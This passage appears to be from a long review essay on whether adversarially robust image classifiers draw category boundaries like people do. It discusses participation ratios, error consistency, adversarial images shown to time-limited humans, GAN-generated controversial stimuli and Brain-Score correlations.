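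CLIP has no fixed list of labels here, so the team instead required a similarity of at least 0.6 between the image and the text. Photographs of cats typically reach only about 0.3 with a short description. Noise still met this condition after adjustment, even though CLIP could have assigned every text a low similarity. As a control, the team replaced the description with a string of random letters. The resulting set was as large as the sets for real scenes, and its samples also looked like noise. The size of CLIP's set therefore doesn't measure how well CLIP has learned what a bedroom is.

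### The trend across 18 networks

If large sets cause adversarial examples, more robust networks should have smaller sets. Salvatore and colleagues found this trend in 18 CIFAR-10 networks, and a similar one on ImageNet, though they give no correlation coefficient. The trend also appears among adversarially trained networks. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for "dog" to 3,016 for "frog". In one with 71.07%, the ratio for "dog" was 133.

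The smaller sets were also further from the starting images. The average squared distance from random noise to the set was close to zero for the least robust networks and about 600 for the most robust, compared with 512 between two random noise images. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern.

Most samples looked like noise, even for robust networks. The exceptions came from the classes with the lowest ratios. In the network with 71.07% robust accuracy, samples for "dog", "deer" and "horse" looked like those animals. These recognizable samples are better evidence of a narrow category than the score, because the program started from noise and could have stopped at any image that the network accepted.

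### How much the starting noise explains

The figure of 3,060 for the ordinary network may partly describe the noise at the start. Pure random noise varies equally in every direction, and $N$ samples of it have a participation ratio of about

$$\frac{D}{1 + D/N}.$$

For $D = 3{,}072$ and a million samples, this is 3,063. The samples hardly moved before the ordinary network accepted them, so they kept almost the same spread. The result shows that almost any noise image has a very close neighbor that the network confidently labels "dog", which is a serious fault, but it doesn't show that the set of such images fills the space. If many thin sheets of paper hung in a room, someone who started at random points and walked each time to the nearest sheet would collect points spread in all three directions, even though the paper took up almost none of the room.

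The low ratios of robust networks are harder to dismiss, since their samples began with the same spread and ended with a much smaller one. But the 0.9 threshold is stricter for these networks, because their confidence on test images they label correctly is usually 60–70%, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks. Part of the trend could therefore come from sampling only the most extreme images that robust networks accept. Setting each network's threshold at its own typical confidence would test this.

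### Photographs are only part of what people accept

The comparison represents the human category with a collection of photographs, not with every image that people would call a dog. People would still call each photograph a dog after a little noise was added in any direction, so the full human set strictly has all 3,072 dimensions. The set for every network in the study also has all 3,072, because the network's probabilities change smoothly. If an image has a probability of 0.95, nearby images in every direction have probabilities above 0.9.

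Adding noisy photographs would hardly affect the participation ratio. Suppose each pixel value varies across the photographs with a standard deviation of 0.25, and their ratio is 10. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, about five brightness steps, adds 0.0004 to the variance in every direction and raises the ratio only to 10.1. Even noise ten times as strong, which is easy to see, raises it only to about 27. Photographs and networks therefore still differ on this measure, but they differ in how evenly the sets spread across directions, not in how many dimensions they have.

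The 2NN estimate would change much more. If the collection contained many noisy copies of each photograph, a copy's closest neighbours would usually be other copies of the same photograph. The distances between these copies depend only on the noise and are almost equal, so the ratios would be close to 1 and the estimate would rise from about 20 into the hundreds. The published value of 20 depends on having one version of each photograph, whereas the program that sampled the networks could stop at any image the networks accepted.

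The claim of an exponential difference could still be right if the two sets have the same number of dimensions but different widths. If people's set were a tenth as wide as the network's in each of 3,000 directions, its volume would be smaller by a factor of $10^{3{,}000}$. Researchers could measure the widths by starting from a photograph of a dog, changing it step by step in many random and chosen directions, and recording where most people stop calling it a dog and where the network stops.

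## Comparing the model's answers with people's

Researchers have to show people and a network the same altered pictures to find out where people stop seeing a dog and where the network stops labeling the picture "dog". Standard robustness tests don't collect people's answers to the altered pictures. They reuse the label someone gave each photograph before it was altered, but a claim about where the boundary lies depends on what people would call the picture afterwards.

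### Giving people and models the same test

People and models need to choose from the same categories for their answers to be comparable. ImageNet has separate classes for dog breeds, so a person who answers "dog" would seem to disagree with a network that answers "Norfolk terrier". Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, avoided this by using experiments in which people had chosen among 16 broad categories. They converted each network's output to the same 16 categories by averaging the probabilities of the ImageNet classes within each one, so every breed counted towards "dog".

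Viewing time also affects the comparison. A person who can study a picture may look again and change their mind, whereas most of these networks process it in a single pass. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, showed most pictures for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain. This makes the two kinds of processing more alike, which suits some questions. But someone who glimpses a dog for a fifth of a second and answers "cat" has made a performance error and still knows what dogs look like, so a test of the boundary claim should let people look for as long as they want.

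The way researchers choose the pictures can also favour one side. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment by Ullman and colleagues, who cropped photographs or reduced their resolution until most people could no longer name the object. The last small reduction lowered people's accuracy by 71 percentage points and that of computer programs by only 14. The paper also describes a test with crops selected by a machine, in which the network had the larger drop in accuracy and people had a small one. In both tests, the side whose limits determined the selection looked more sensitive to the reduction.

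A model's score should be compared with a realistic maximum, because people disagree with one another. Suppose eight of ten people call a picture a dog and two call it a lion. A model that gives only one answer can match at most 80% of them. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling, and they usually estimate it by predicting each person's answer from the majority of the others. Two people picked at random from these ten would agree only 64% of the time, so a model that matches people as often as they match each other may still be well below the ceiling.

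### Error consistency

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different images. Error consistency measures whether they fail on the same ones more often than chance would predict. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share of images that both get right or both get wrong is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Error consistency compares this with the observed share, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

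$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two observers with 80% accuracy would, by chance, both be right on 64% of images and both be wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 76%, their error consistency is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance.

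*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives a more concrete interpretation of $\kappa$. When two observers are equally accurate, $\kappa$ is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other to produce the same overlap. In the example, the second observer copies a quarter of the answers and works out the rest independently. The copied answers match every time and the others match 68% of the time, so the overlap is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.76.

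A difference in accuracy between two observers limits how high their error consistency can be. In one experiment with silhouettes, people averaged 75% and networks 54%. With those accuracies, one observer must be right and the other wrong on at least 21% of images, so their error consistency cannexceed about 0.56, even if the less accurate observer fails on every image the other gets wrong. If one observer makes no errors, the score is always zero.

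The measure also does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person calls a blurred dog a cat and a network calls it a truck, they count as consistent because both are wrong. A high score is therefore good evidence that the same images are hard for both, but weaker evidence that they draw the boundary of "dog" in the same place.

### Similar accuracy, different errors

The 2020 study by Geirhos and colleagues used the conflict images described earlier, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. It included CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections whose designers modelled it on the brain's visual system.

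| Pair of observers | Error consistency on conflict images |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The brain-inspired network failed on much the same images as an ordinary ResNet-50, and its errors were no more like people's than AlexNet's were. But the low error consistency between networks and people partly reflects the networks' low accuracy. The test counts a conflict image's shape as the correct answer, and most networks answered with its texture. If people were right on 80% of the images and a network on 20%, their error consistency could be no higher than 0.12.

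Geirhos's group ran a much larger comparison in 2021, with 90 people, 52 models and 17 sets of unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes and several kinds of noise. The best models were now more accurate than people on most of the sets, at least when people saw the images only briefly, but the models' errors had changed less than their accuracy. People still tended to fail on different images from the models, while most models failed on the same images, even when they had been trained in very different ways. In many cases, but not all, larger training sets made the models' errors more like people's.

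Geirhos and colleagues tested five ResNet-50s with different amounts of adversarial training. Those with more of it relied more on shape in the conflict images, as people do, but performed worse on randomly damaged images. Rotating images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%, even though rotation doesn't change what an object is. A model can therefore become more like people in the cues it uses while its category boundaries still differ from theirs on simple rotations.

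Klein and colleagues later recalculated the 2021 results with error margins, which earlier papers had usually left out. People were still clearly more consistent with each other than with the models. Differences between individual models were much less certain, because each model's range overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. With 400 images, the uncertainty in a single comparison can span about 0.2, roughly as large as the whole gap between people and machines. The team recommends at least 1,000 images per observer and an accuracy of about 75%.

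Error consistency also depends on whose answers serve as the reference. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) applied it to recordings from monkeys' brains and found an average of 0.13 between networks and monkeys, compared with 0.22 between monkeys. The study attributes at least part of the lower agreement reported for people to differences in accuracy. The gap between networks and people is real, but the early figures probably overstated it. More recent models outperform people on several of the artificial distortions in LAION-C, and their errors there also match people's only partly.

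### Can adversarial images mislead people?

The usual argument from adversarial examples depends on people being immune to them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this with 38 people. They designed each change to an image to mislead ten networks at once, because changes that work on many networks are more likely to work on another observer. They also gave some of the networks an initial layer that blurs the image away from its centre, as the eye does.

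Each person saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of noise images, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The adversarial patterns could change each pixel by at most 32/255, which is four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. Since any strong pattern might make a picture harder to see, the researchers also tested pictures with the same patterns added upside down. The table shows how many people were less accurate on the adversarial images than on both the unaltered images and those with upside-down patterns.

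| Choice | People tested | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than with the pattern upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In a further test, people had to choose between two labels that were both wrong. For example, they might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards the target label "dog", and have to answer "cat" or "dog". People chose the target label more than half the time for all three pairs of labels, which a general loss of image quality can't explain.

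These results are evidence against the idea that adversarial patterns mean nothing to people. But people who could look for as long as they liked generally still saw the original object. The boundary claim is about the answer people give when they have time to look, so a network that calls the altered cat a dog is still wrong. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain may correct the first impression, though they did not test this.

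Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people can guess a machine's label for an adversarial image more often than chance, but Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers dispute the interpretation of this result. Whoever is right, someone might choose "crossword puzzle" only because the other options fit even less. Success at this task suggests that people can notice some of the cues behind a network's answer, but it gives the boundary claim little support, because people may not apply the label themselves.

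A 2023 experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo provides more direct evidence on that claim. They used adversarially trained networks to design image changes that shifted the categories people reported. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues cite the experiment in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) among the evidence that robust networks have something in common with biological vision. If a change leads both people and a robust network to classify an image as a dog, the network's answer should change. But when a change is strong enough to switch both answers, the result does not show whether a weaker change would have switched only one.

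### Pictures that divide two robust models

Reznik and colleagues looked for that point with controversial stimuli, images designed to make two models disagree. If two models label an image differently, at most one of them can match what people see.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte had earlier tried this on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When they compared an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one, people tended to agree with the robust model, which is a point in favour of adversarial training. When both models were robust, however, the pictures were often unrecognisable, so people's answers were little evidence of where the boundaries between categories lie.

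To get recognisable pictures, Reznik and colleagues used BigGAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers and a choice of classes into an image resembling a photograph. They did not change pixels directly. A search program adjusted the generator's inputs until one classifier, $f$, gave a high probability to class $A$ and the other, $g$, gave a high probability to class $B$. For a picture $x$, it tried to minimise

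$$-\log f(A \mid x) - \log g(B \mid x).$$

The sum is 0.21 if both probabilities are 0.9, but 2.31 if one is 0.99 and the other is 0.1, so the search cannot succeed by raising only one classifier's probability. The program tested 22 candidates in each round and used the results to choose the next ones. It needed no gradients, so gradient masking could not have affected it.

The four classifiers, which form six pairs, were adversarially trained on ImageNet with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. The eight classes were golden retriever, lion, tailed frog, indigo bird, container ship, garbage truck, race car and military plane. The two classifiers in a pair can be assigned different classes in 56 ways. The researchers kept three pictures for each combination of pair and assignment, or 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 in total.

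Sixty people judged 168 pictures each, and every picture received ten judgements. They chose between the two labels in dispute, said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing, and had no time limit. The researchers compared the scores that the models gave the same two labels.

| Model | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Agreement with people on pictures targeting the model |
|---|---|---|
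| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% |

A person's answer matched the majority answer of the other nine people 85.0–86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not meaningless. The four models did no better on the clearer pictures. They agreed with people 45.3–54.5% of the time on pictures that all ten people labelled the same way, and 48.0–52.6% of the time when people said they were certain. When a person was certain, the majority answer of the other people matched theirs more than 92% of the time.

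Comparing confidence as well as labels gave slightly better results for two models. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation, ResNet-101 scored 0.10 and ConvNeXt-L 0.15. The other two models' scores were not significantly above zero.

### Why the targeted models scored 50%

The four models' agreement with people averages 50% in the table because of how the test pairs the models, not because of guessing. Each picture has two labels, and the two targeted models always choose different ones, so every human answer matches exactly one of them. If ConvNeXt-L matches people on 60% of the pictures it shares with Swin-L, Swin-L must match them on the other 40%. The average across all four models therefore has to be 50%.

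The design did not determine how the matches would be divided among the models. A model with the same category boundaries as people would have agreed with them in almost every dispute, and the other three would have averaged less than 50%. Reznik and colleagues checked this by replacing the human answers with simulated ones based on one model's predictions, with enough random variation to reproduce the disagreement among real people. That model then scored 85.5–87.9% on the pictures that targeted it, and the result was similar whichever of the four models they used.

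The simulation answers the objection that the experiment's design guaranteed chance-level agreement for each model. No model clearly outperformed the others in the experiment. Each took part in 504 disputes and agreed with most people in only about half of them, so each labelled roughly 250 recognisable pictures differently from most people. Many of these pictures were easy for people, and a strict boundary claim is incompatible with so many errors on easy pictures.

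These results don't show how often such errors occur on ordinary photographs, because the search kept only pictures on which one of the two models had to be wrong. Even a model that errs on one photograph in a million could score 50% against another with the same error rate. Selecting pictures this way lowers agreement because it picks out each model's particular weaknesses.

Models agreed with people more often when the search had not targeted them. When Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four models on pictures designed to make the other three disagree, agreement with people rose to 64.6–72.0%. They also tested 17 other robust models from RobustBench on all 1,008 pictures.

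| Comparison on all 1,008 pictures | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| One of the 17 models and a person | 67.3% |
| Two of the 17 models | 67.2% |
| Two people | 81.3% |
| A person and the majority of the others | 85.9% |

This comparison is fairer because the search did not use these models, but it still favours people somewhat. The pictures came from a search for disagreements between models, and models with similar training probably share some weaknesses. Nobody can search a person's brain for pictures in the same way, and the researchers acknowledge that individual people may have hidden weaknesses too. The experiment with cropped photographs is a reason to take this seriously, since its result depended on who had selected the crops. Even so, the 14-point difference between models and people is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation among observers.

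Across the 17 models, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with robust accuracy, clean accuracy or model size. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. With so few models, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be significant, so the test could have missed a modest one. All 17 models were adversarially trained, so the result does not show whether robust models match people better than ordinary ones. It does suggest that a higher RobustBench ranking does not reliably bring a model closer to human categories.

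The study also covers only one threat model, eight classes and a single trained copy of each model. Golden retrievers were the only dogs, and no other class was a close relative, so the pictures do not test the boundary between dogs and wolves. The generator's images are unlike most photographs, although people usually agreed about what they showed.

### Human likeness and robustness in 144 models

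Researchers have also tested the link in reverse, asking whether models that resemble people are more robust. Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 144 models on 105 measures from Brain-Score, a collection of tests for similarity to biological vision. Some measures compare a network's internal values with brain recordings. Others, including the error consistency scores from 2021, compare its answers with people's. A third group consists mostly of accuracy tests on difficult images, such as those in ImageNet-C.

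For each group, the table shows the percentage of variation in robust accuracy that a model's average score in that group explains. At 100%, the average would predict robust accuracy perfectly.

| Average score | Epsilon 0.25/255 | Epsilon 0.5/255 | Epsilon 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Similarity to people's answers | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on vision tasks | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

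Similarity to people's answers is almost useless for predicting robust accuracy once epsilon reaches 0.5/255. The attacks in the study are very weak, since even the strongest changes each pixel by only one brightness step. Hoak and colleagues chose them because stronger attacks would have reduced many models' accuracy to zero and hidden the differences between them. The study therefore provides little evidence about robustness at 4/255, the limit RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

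Some individual measures were more informative than the averages. At the largest epsilon, the brain measure that had the strongest positive correlation with robustness compared networks with recordings from V2, an early visual area, in monkeys viewing natural textures. Among the accuracy tests, robustness correlated most strongly with results on conflict images, where more robust models named the shape more often. Many other measures had weak or negative correlations, which helps explain why the averages predict so little.

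The shape result may come mainly from adversarial training, which raised both robust accuracy and the use of shape in the five ResNet-50s from 2021. In the comparison of 48 ResNet-50s described earlier, shape bias was no longer linked to success against attacks once the researchers excluded the adversarially trained models. Hoak and colleagues hope that developers can make models more secure by training them to process texture and shape as people do. Their correlations are consistent with this, but testing it would require changing how a model uses shape without training it on attacks.

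Hoak and colleagues had to leave out seven networks with a first stage modelled on the primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run properly on them. Earlier researchers had reported that this stage improves robustness, but Hoak and colleagues suspect that it may partly have hidden the gradient from weaker attacks.

### How robust models can resemble the brain and still disagree with people

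Other evidence links robustness more closely with biological vision. Across 40 networks, robust accuracy correlated at 0.77 with how well a network's internal values predicted the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex of macaques. Robust networks also responded less to very fine stripes than ordinary networks did, which made them more similar to those cells.

Reznik and colleagues cite further studies from 2025 and 2026 in which researchers used networks to design pictures that change the activity of cells in monkeys' brains. One found that adversarially trained networks gave stronger control over this activity than ordinary ones. Together with Gaziv's results on human answers and the metamers that people recognise more easily, this finding is good evidence that adversarial training makes some of a network's responses more like those of people and monkeys.

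None of this requires the network's categories to have the same boundaries as people's. The primary visual cortex responds to simple patterns, such as edges and stripes, before the brain identifies a dog. A network could process edges much as a monkey does and still combine them into the wrong category. The difference in brain area may also explain why the 40-network comparison found a strong correlation while Hoak's average over many brain measures showed a weak one, though the two also used different models and attacks.

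A network can be a useful guide to changing people's answers even if its boundary between two categories differs from theirs. Suppose a picture changes from a frog into a dog in ten steps. A robust network starts classifying it as a dog at step 3, and people start seeing a dog at step 7. Going through all ten steps changes both answers, but at steps 3 to 6 the network classifies the picture as a dog while people still see a frog. Gaziv's experiment shows that both answers can change in the same direction, while Reznik's search finds pictures like those at steps 3 to 6, where the answers differ.

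Adversarial training is unlikely to remove that region, because many of the disputed pictures are probably much farther than epsilon from any training photograph. At that distance, the boundary's position depends on the network's design, its ordinary training and chance.

Reznik and colleagues suggest trying classifiers that learn what the images in each class look like as a whole, instead of only how the classes differ. On digits and CIFAR-10, such models predicted people's answers to controversial stimuli better than the other models tested. They also cite work from 2024 in which classifiers built from text-to-image generators made errors similar to people's. Nobody has yet shown that this approach gives human-like boundaries on ImageNet. A suitable test would use new controversial stimuli that target these classifiers, since images designed to make other models disagree could miss the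 weaknesses particular to these.
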